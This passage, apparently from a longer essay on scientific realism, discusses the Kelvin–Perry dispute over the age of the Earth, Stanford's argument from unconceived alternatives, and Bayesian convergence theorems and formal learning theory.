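In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned his assumption that heat moves no more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface. If it moves more easily down there, heat from the deep interior can keep replacing what escapes through the crust. The steep rise in temperature with depth found in mines can then last much longer than Kelvin thought. Perry calculated that if the interior conducted heat ten times better than the crust, the Earth would be 56 times as old as Kelvin had estimated.

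He also considered an interior that flows and mixes. If only the top 50 km is solid, and the temperature there rises by 36.5°C per km, as it does near the surface, the mixed interior must now be at about 1,800°C. The heat leaking through this solid layer lowers the temperature of the whole planet by about one part in 2.9 billion each year. Cooling from 3,900°C (Kelvin's 7,000°F) to 1,800°C would then take about 2.2 billion years. This calculation is rough, but American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) gives Perry's own result as up to 2 or 3 billion years, and adds that modern computer models support the reasoning.

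Kelvin thought the Earth must be solid inside because it barely yields to the pull of the tides. But a material can be rigid for hours and still flow over millions of years. Kelvin liked to show audiences a slab of shoemaker's wax that broke if struck but let bullets sink through it over a year. Perry alluded to the wax in a letter to Kelvin, who missed the point.

Kelvin conceded that underground heat alone would allow the Earth to be 4,000 million years old, but said the Sun's heat ruled that out. Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* reprints a reply in which he also denied that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. This answered only part of Perry's case. So the apparent agreement between the two methods did harm, because when one turned out to be flawed, Kelvin used the other to defend the result.

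### Why Kelvin was wrong

For the Earth, Kelvin's most important mistake was the one Perry found, the assumption that the interior does not flow. The popular explanation is that Kelvin did not know about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radium gives off heat, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford soon argued that this undid Kelvin's limit, a view Burchfield's book shares. But including radioactive heat would barely have changed Kelvin's calculation. In 100 million years, conduction brings heat to the surface from only the top 100 km or so, a layer that contains only about 5 percent of the volume of the mantle, the thick shell of rock beneath the crust.

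The other methods failed for different reasons. The Sun shines because hydrogen in its core fuses into helium, which nobody knew at the time. Joly assumed that sodium stays in the sea, but much of it ends up in salt deposits and in the rocks of the sea floor. So no single physical assumption produced the agreement. The scientists all expected to find the same number, and they had enough freedom in choosing their assumptions to find it.

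Radioactivity provided a much better way to measure the Earth's age. Uranium turns into lead at a fixed rate, so the ratio of lead to uranium in a mineral shows how long ago it formed. Half of any amount of uranium-238 decays in 4.47 billion years, and half of any uranium-235 in 0.70 billion, and each ends as a different form of lead. Geologists can therefore date the same crystal in two ways. The main assumption behind both is that no lead has escaped, and if some has, the two dates usually disagree. In 1956 the American geochemist Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to put the age of the Earth at 4.55 billion years, an estimate that has hardly changed since. Many geologists had resisted the first radioactive dates because they had got used to an estimate of 100 million years.

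### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Nobody in 1862 had thought of nuclear fusion, so Kelvin could consider every energy source known to physics, rule out all but gravity, and still be wrong. In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned him that atoms might have "locked up in them energies of the first order of magnitude". But this was a guess, and nobody could calculate anything from it.

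Scientists often support a theory about things they can't observe directly by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Theorems about what we would learn from unlimited evidence generally make the same assumption. Kyle Stanford argues that in fundamental science, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence equally well, including some that later scientists accepted.

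Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the eggs and sperm. On this theory, a child's hands resemble a parent's because particles from the parent's hands helped to form them. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that the parent's hands and the child's might both come from material passed down the generations, with neither causing the other.

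Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, did think of this. He transfused blood between rabbits of different colours, found no sign of the donors' colour in the offspring, and in 1875 proposed that inherited material passes down a line of descent. But he thought that the elements that build the body are used up, and that parents pass on only those left over. He didn't consider that the same element might both build the body and be passed on. Weismann didn't consider that all cells might contain the same hereditary material.

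Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. His argument relies on scientists' recurring failure to think of alternatives, which affected even very good theorists such as Darwin, Galton and Weismann. Unlike Laudan's argument, it doesn't depend on counting successful theories that turned out false.

The historical premise is open to question, because biologists ignored or rejected some of the alternatives that were proposed. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, two years before Darwin's theory of heredity, and the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries proposed in 1889 that the nucleus of every cell contains the full set of hereditary particles. This is a different failing from never thinking of the alternatives, although a realist can't take much comfort from it. Aaron Novick and Raphael Scholl argued in 2020 that biologists have long distrusted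 theories supported only by how well they explain things. Biologists also want separate evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect, as later geneticists did before accepting that genes are made of DNA.

### Replies to Stanford

Hajizadeh (2021), in *Convergence argument against the challenge of "unconceived alternative theories"*, points out that Stanford needs the missing alternatives to be radically different from the accepted theory. If they mostly refine it, scientists can miss many of them and still be roughly right. Heredity gives mixed evidence. Darwin, Galton and Weismann all believed that parents pass on tiny material units, and geneticists still do. But Darwin's theory was mainly about where the units come from, and he was wrong about that. Hajizadeh also cites replies from Michael Devitt, who holds that scientists now have better methods for finding alternatives,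 and Samuel Ruhmkorff, who holds that our inability to list every alternative doesn't show that there are a great many.

Hajizadeh's argument starts from simultaneous discoveries. If there were endless theories to choose from, two people working separately would hardly ever hit on the same one, yet it happens often. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases. Several scientists arrived at the conservation of energy in the 1840s, some by studying engines and others through experiments on electricity and magnetism or philosophical ideas about a single force in nature. Hajizadeh adds that theories developed separately, such as those of electricity and magnetism, have merged into more powerful ones. If each theory had a tiny chance ε of being true, the chance that both were true would be ε × ε, so successful mergers ought to be extremely rare.

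Multiplying the two chances assumes that scientists choose theories independently, even though they share training, instruments and problems. This shared background may explain why they often arrive at the same idea, but it also means they can miss the same one. In the 1770s, to take one of Hajizadeh's examples, Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated oxygen, and both explained it using phlogiston, which does not exist. Their independent discoveries are good evidence that there was a new gas but no evidence for the theory they shared. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out simultaneous mistakes, such as the magnets that Ritz and Weiss thought they had found in atoms.

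Perrin's case is a better test of Stanford's argument. In 2005 Sherrilyn Roush argued that Perrin had avoided the problem by testing a modest claim, that matter consists of separate pieces too small to see. The only alternative to that claim is that it is false, so he did not have to list rival theories. Stanford disagreed in 2009. To measure how strongly Perrin's results favour atoms, we need to know how likely those results would be if atoms did not exist, and that depends partly on theories nobody has thought of. The 20 percent chance of a shared fault in the calculation at the start of this section was a guess of this kind. Stanford's point is fair for exact probabilities, but a century of new methods, including microscopes that show individual atoms on a surface, has made it very hard to believe that a shared fault explains the agreement.

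### Vickers on findings that will last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to list alternatives. He thinks a claim will last if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists are willing to call it an established fact without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He holds that scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard.

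The age of the Earth seems to fit, because the figure of 100 million years would have failed the test. Burchfield notes that few scientists worked on the question at any time, and that for most of the period nearly all of them were British. Perry and Goodchild disagreed with the accepted figure. By contrast, almost every chemist and physicist in the world now accepts atoms.

Vickers's test can also be applied in practice. In 2023 he and his colleagues e-mailed 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to ask whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied, so a survey like this can be used to establish a consensus only if the people who don't reply think much like those who do.

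The ether is an awkward case, since nearly all physicists accepted it in 1880. Vickers can answer that there were too few physicists then and their views were not diverse enough. But if nineteenth-century communities don't count, the test has a record of only several decades, which is a short time to have gone without failures. The test also needs limits for how large and diverse a community must be, and anyone who sets them after seeing which claims failed can always exclude the failures.

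Agreement among scientists has the same weakness as agreement among methods. Most of the 95 percent have not checked the claim themselves, and rely on a few specialists and the same textbooks. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggests, as was the agreement among Birge's eight results. Vickers can reply that in a large and varied community somebody usually has a motive to attack a weak claim. But Stanford thinks that in modern science, peer review, competition for grants and very large projects discourage scientists from pursuing radical alternatives, so a strong consensus may partly reflect how few people are in a position to look for them.

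## What unlimited evidence would guarantee

The tests so far all rely on the evidence scientists actually have, but some philosophers and mathematicians have asked what would happen if people never stopped collecting evidence. If endless inquiry were bound to reach the truth, the record of abandoned theories might only mean that science has a long way to go.

### Truth as the end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce built this idea into his definition of truth. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he wrote that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light, which one person might measure from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others in a laboratory. Peirce said that as they perfected their methods, their results would "move steadily together toward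 a destined centre".

Around 1940 the results had converged, but on a value that was too low. Peirce allowed for such episodes, writing that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely and could even make everyone accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. He held that the truth would still be whatever investigators would conclude if they went on long enough, even if those investigators belonged to another species.

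This makes the claim of convergence very hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on inquiry stopping too early. It also makes it hard to say what is true about things that have left no trace, such as the contents of a lost ancient book. Peirce replied that nobody should assume a clear question will stay unanswered forever, since a few years earlier nobody had expected to learn what stars are made of. But he also called the prospect of agreement a "great hope". According to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018), Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry.

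Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, tried to justify induction without that hope. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he accepted David Hume's argument that nobody can prove that our methods of predicting the future will work. He compared us to a patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will help but knows that nothing else could. For Reichenbach, the aim of prediction is to find the limit of a frequency, such as the value that the share of heads approaches in an endless series of coin tosses. His rule is to guess that the limit equals the share observed so far, and to update the guess after every toss.

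This works because, if the share of heads has a limit of 0.6, the observed share eventually stays within any given margin of 0.6, however small. Anyone who keeps guessing the observed share will be that close from then on. If the share has no limit, no method can find one. In the series one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, for example, the share of heads swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

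Reichenbach admitted that other rules have the same guarantee. Someone who guesses 0.9 for the first million tosses and the observed share after that will also find the limit whenever one exists. He thought the choice between such rules mattered little because they all lead to the same value, but it matters a great deal to anyone who stops before the millionth toss.

### A coin of unknown bias

Bayesians represent opinions as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, so they can say more about the short run. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, but Ann and Ben don't know this. Ann starts by treating every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads and t tails, she multiplies the weight she gave to each possible chance p by pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ, the probability of those tosses if p is right, and then rescales the weights so that they total 1. Ben uses the same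 rule, but he starts with the opinion Ann would have after seeing 4 heads in 20 tosses, so he suspects that the coin favours tails.

If exactly 60 percent of the tosses come up heads, their opinions change like this:

| Tosses | Heads | Ann's estimate | Range Ann is 95% sure of | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025–0.975 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.53 |
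| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.59 |

With ten times as many tosses, Ann's range is about a third as wide. Ben's suspicion counted as much as 20 tosses, so it has little effect after 1,000 real ones. The evidence for 0.6 over 0.5 also builds up very fast. Six heads in ten tosses is only 1.2 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.6 as it is if the chance is 0.5. For 100 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the factor is 7.5, and for 1,000 it is about 560 million.

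### Two theorems

A similar result holds far beyond coins. Paul Lévy proved the basic version in 1937, and Joseph Doob later extended it. It assumes that a reasoner's opinions obey the laws of probability, that the reasoner revises them by Ann's rule, and that the complete, endless record of observations would settle whether a hypothesis is true. The reasoner must then be certain, in the sense of giving it probability 1, that their probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic. It requires that any two possible worlds differ in something the reasoner will eventually observe.

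In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two reasoners see the same evidence, and agree from the start about which events have probability zero, then each is certain that the differences between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero.

Together these theorems seem to give believers in convergence what they want, because the evidence would lead people with different initial opinions to the same correct answer. The philosopher Simon Huttegger notes in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that Bayesians use the theorems to explain why arbitrary initial opinions need not matter much.

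### The truth has to be on the list

If the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6, someone who is certain that the coin is fair will never learn this, because they give every other chance a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Someone who considers only chances from 0 to 0.5 won't learn it either, and will become more and more confident that the chance is very close to 0.5.

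For a coin, giving some weight to every possible chance is an easy way to avoid this. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can do the same for every pattern. Take any program that gives a probability for the next digit in a series of zeros and ones. A second program can run the first one and always produce the digit with the lower probability. The resulting series follows a definite law, but the first program never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. It therefore gives the first n digits a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ, and the whole series a probability of zero.

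The theorem about agreement has the same weakness. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes its condition as requiring opinions to start out sufficiently close. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes from Putnam's argument that people can hope to converge only if they already share substantive assumptions about the world. Scientists are worse off than the program, because the true theory may be one nobody has conceived.

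Giving the truth some weight isn't always enough either. Some processes have infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the number of particles a radioactive sample might emit in an hour. David Freedman proved in 1963 that in such cases a reasoner can give some probability to every neighbourhood, however small, of the true answer and still become more and more certain of a false one. Belot (2013) points out in *Bayesian Orgulity* that some starting opinions always lead to the truth in these cases, but they are special.

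The evidence also has to bear on the question. Belot imagines someone trying to learn from a series of tosses whether a coin favours heads or tails and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will eventually settle the first question but never the second. Likewise, even endless records of where the planets appear in the sky could not have decided between Tycho's system and Copernicus's. Van Fraassen can accept the theorems for everything observable and still ask why anyone should expect them to apply where two theories agree on every possible observation.

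### Belot's criticism

Clark Glymour and John Earman pointed out long before Belot that these theorems guarantee only that a reasoner expects to reach the truth, because the probability of 1 is the reasoner's own. A person who is certain that the coin is fair is also certain of having already reached the truth. An astronomer in 1500 who gave all their probability to Earth-centred theories would have been just as sure of success as one who gave some to the right answer.

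Belot thinks this is worse than a limitation, because it obliges Bayesians to be arrogant. Suppose a series of zeros and ones records which of two points on a tumbling moon of Saturn is closer to the planet, second by second, and a reasoner wants to know whether the series is periodic. Any finite stretch of digits fits both answers. Belot considers open-minded reasoners, for whom, whatever they have seen, some further digits would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and others would lower it below that. One can therefore construct a series that makes such a reasoner change sides forever, by repeatedly adding digits that raise the probability to at least one half and then digits that lower it below that.

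These troublesome series are also typical in one mathematical sense. If two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a growing series, and one wants to confuse the reasoner, that player can always succeed, whatever the other does. Yet the reasoner has to assign probability zero to ever meeting such a series.

One Bayesian reply comes from Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), who argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's standard defeats itself because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the game, a player can add enough heads to push the share of heads close to 1, then on the next turn enough tails to push it close to 0, and so on. A typical series of coin tosses, in Belot's sense, therefore has no limiting frequency, and hardly anybody believes that about real coins. This seems a strong reply to his use of "typical",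 but it doesn't show that a reasoner should be certain of success. Cisewski and colleagues suggest that being modest instead means letting new shared evidence settle disputes with rivals.

Huttegger argued in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that most of the trouble disappears if we read the theorems as being about arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. His 2022 paper uses a version of probability theory with infinitely small and infinitely large numbers, in which a reasoner can assign a real chance to failure on questions that no finite data could approximately answer. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, finds that success is typical even in Belot's sense for several natural classes of simpler questions, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not.

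Others would give up one of the laws of probability, countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. In an example adapted from Lin (2025), *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, a reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and divides the other half among "the first raven that isn't black will be number 1", "number 2" and so on. If the shares are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, ten black ravens in a row raise the probability of "all ravens are black" to 99.9 percent. Without countable additivity, the reasoner could instead divide the half evenly, giving each possibility a probability of zero. Each black raven would then rule out only a possibility that already had probability zero, so the probability of "all ravens are black" would stay at 1/2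 forever.

Countable additivity forbids the even division. Adam Elga argued in 2016 that rational people may drop this law, which lets them admit that they might never reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart made a similar proposal in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019). But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the opinions Elga, Nielsen and Stewart recommended as modest can converge to certainty in a falsehood. So the theorems depend heavily on countable additivity, which is why Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly called it "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" in 1994.

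Lin suggests treating convergence as a basic requirement on rational opinion, rather than deriving it from countable additivity, and rejects the even division because it violates that requirement. He also uses this to answer the complaint that the long run has no bearing on what to believe today, since the requirement restricts the opinions a person may start with. But it doesn't set how fast a person must converge. For any given number of black ravens, a person who starts with a small enough probability for "all ravens are black" can still doubt it after seeing that many and satisfy the requirement.

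### No general deadline

In the coin example, the number of tosses needed depends heavily on the question. To estimate the chance of heads to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, 10,000 tosses are enough, whatever the true chance is. But no number of tosses is always enough to find out whether the coin is exactly fair. If the chance of heads is 0.51, the expected excess of heads reaches two standard deviations after about 10,000 tosses. If it is 0.501, this takes about a million tosses, and if it is 0.5001, about a hundred million.

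A Bayesian who accepts countable additivity does get deadlines of a kind. For any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a schedule that sets a date for reaching each degree of accuracy, and the Bayesian is that confident of meeting every date. But this confidence is again only the Bayesian's own, and someone with different starting opinions will have different dates.

Reasoners who drop countable additivity can lose even this schedule. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published two conditions that he thought would guarantee them one. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, constructed a reasoner who meets both conditions and is certain of reaching the truth, but has no such schedule.

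### Guessing that nothing more will turn up

Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold founded learning theory in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly later developed it for the philosophy of science. Its central question is whether some rule for making guesses would settle on the right answer in *every* case that the inquirer's background assumptions allow. The theory doesn't rely on anybody's starting probabilities.

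Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of elementary particle exist, and she always guesses that the kinds found so far are all there are. If the number is finite, however large, and every kind eventually shows up, there will be a last discovery. From then on her guess is right, and she never changes it.

She can't know when that moment has come. Physicists found the tau neutrino in 2000 and the Higgs boson in 2012, so in 2011, after eleven years without a new particle, her rule would still have left out the Higgs.

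No cleverer rule can fix this. Suppose the physicist has a rule for announcing that the list is complete, and in a world with 17 kinds she would make the announcement some time after finding the seventeenth. In a world with an eighteenth kind that shows up only after that point, her data up to then would be the same, so she would wrongly announce that the list is complete.

Her success also depends on the number being finite. If it is infinite, every guess she makes will be wrong, and no method is sure to find out, even in the end, whether it is finite. In some possible world, no new kinds turn up until she concludes that the number is finite. Then they keep turning up until she concludes that it is infinite, then they stop again, and so on. If she never changed her conclusion in response, she would be wrong in a world where the current trend continued forever. Belot built his troublesome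 series in the same way, and he accepts that every method, Bayesian or not, fails on such questions. He objects only that Bayesians are certain they will succeed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the general rule for which questions a method can eventually answer correctly. Each possible answer must be equivalent to a possibly infinite list of claims joined by "or", and evidence must eventually refute any claim on the list that is false. "The number of kinds is finite" meets this condition because it means "at most 1, or at most 2, or at most 3" and so on, and finding more kinds than a claim allows refutes it. "The number is infinite" can't be written as such a list.

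Like Reichenbach's rule, learning in the limit permits any behaviour in the short run. Learning theorists therefore also ask for as few changes of mind as possible. The physicist who guesses that no kinds remain undiscovered changes her mind once for each discovery. A rival who guesses that there is one more kind must eventually drop that guess if nothing turns up, and may have to return to it if a new kind is discovered later. So guessing the simplest answer avoids extra changes of mind, even if the world is not simple.

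Oliver Schulte applied this to particle reactions. His method looks for conservation laws, such as the law that total electric charge never changes, and picks those that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. On the reactions he used, its predictions match those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, including laws for "muon number" and "tau number", which count two families of particles. But neutrinos change from one family to another in flight, so these two numbers are not strictly conserved. The method has to drop those laws once its data include such changes, and it could not have given a date by which such surprises would end.

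### When people can know that they have arrived

Settling permanently on the right answer is different from knowing that one has done so. Which of these is possible depends on the question.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Can a rule be sure to end up right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a planet as big as Mercury inside Mercury's orbit? | A search finds it | A complete search rules it out | Yes, by a date one can set in advance |
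| Is there another kind of particle? | A discovery settles it | No evidence ever settles it | Yes, but with no deadline |
| Are all ravens black? | No evidence ever settles it | One white raven settles it | Yes, but with no deadline |
| Is the number of kinds of particle finite? | No evidence ever settles it | No evidence ever settles it | No |

People can know they have the answer when they have found what they were looking for, as astronomers did with Neptune. They can also know it when the search is finite, or when they want a quantity only to within a stated margin, such as the flattening of the Earth to the nearest tenth of a percent.

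Even this knowledge depends on background assumptions. Astronomers searching for a planet assume that it would reflect enough light to be seen, and scientists who report a margin of error assume that their instruments have no shared fault.

Scientists may already be right about some exact values, laws without exceptions and lists that claim to be complete, but never be able to establish it. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989), Kelly and Glymour read convergent realism as the claim that science eventually answers each clear question, and they distinguish answering every question by some single time from answering each in its own time. Science could do the second without ever doing the first. For example, physicists who kept improving a measurement of the fine-structure constant might eventually get every decimal place right without ever having all of them right at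 once.

The claim that general relativity is close to the truth, with no large correction still to come, is like the claim that there are no undiscovered kinds of particle. One failed prediction could refute it, but it would remain unproven however many predictions succeeded. The claim that general relativity's equations will give Mercury's position to within an arcsecond for the next century is much more modest, and astronomers will know in a hundred years whether it was true.
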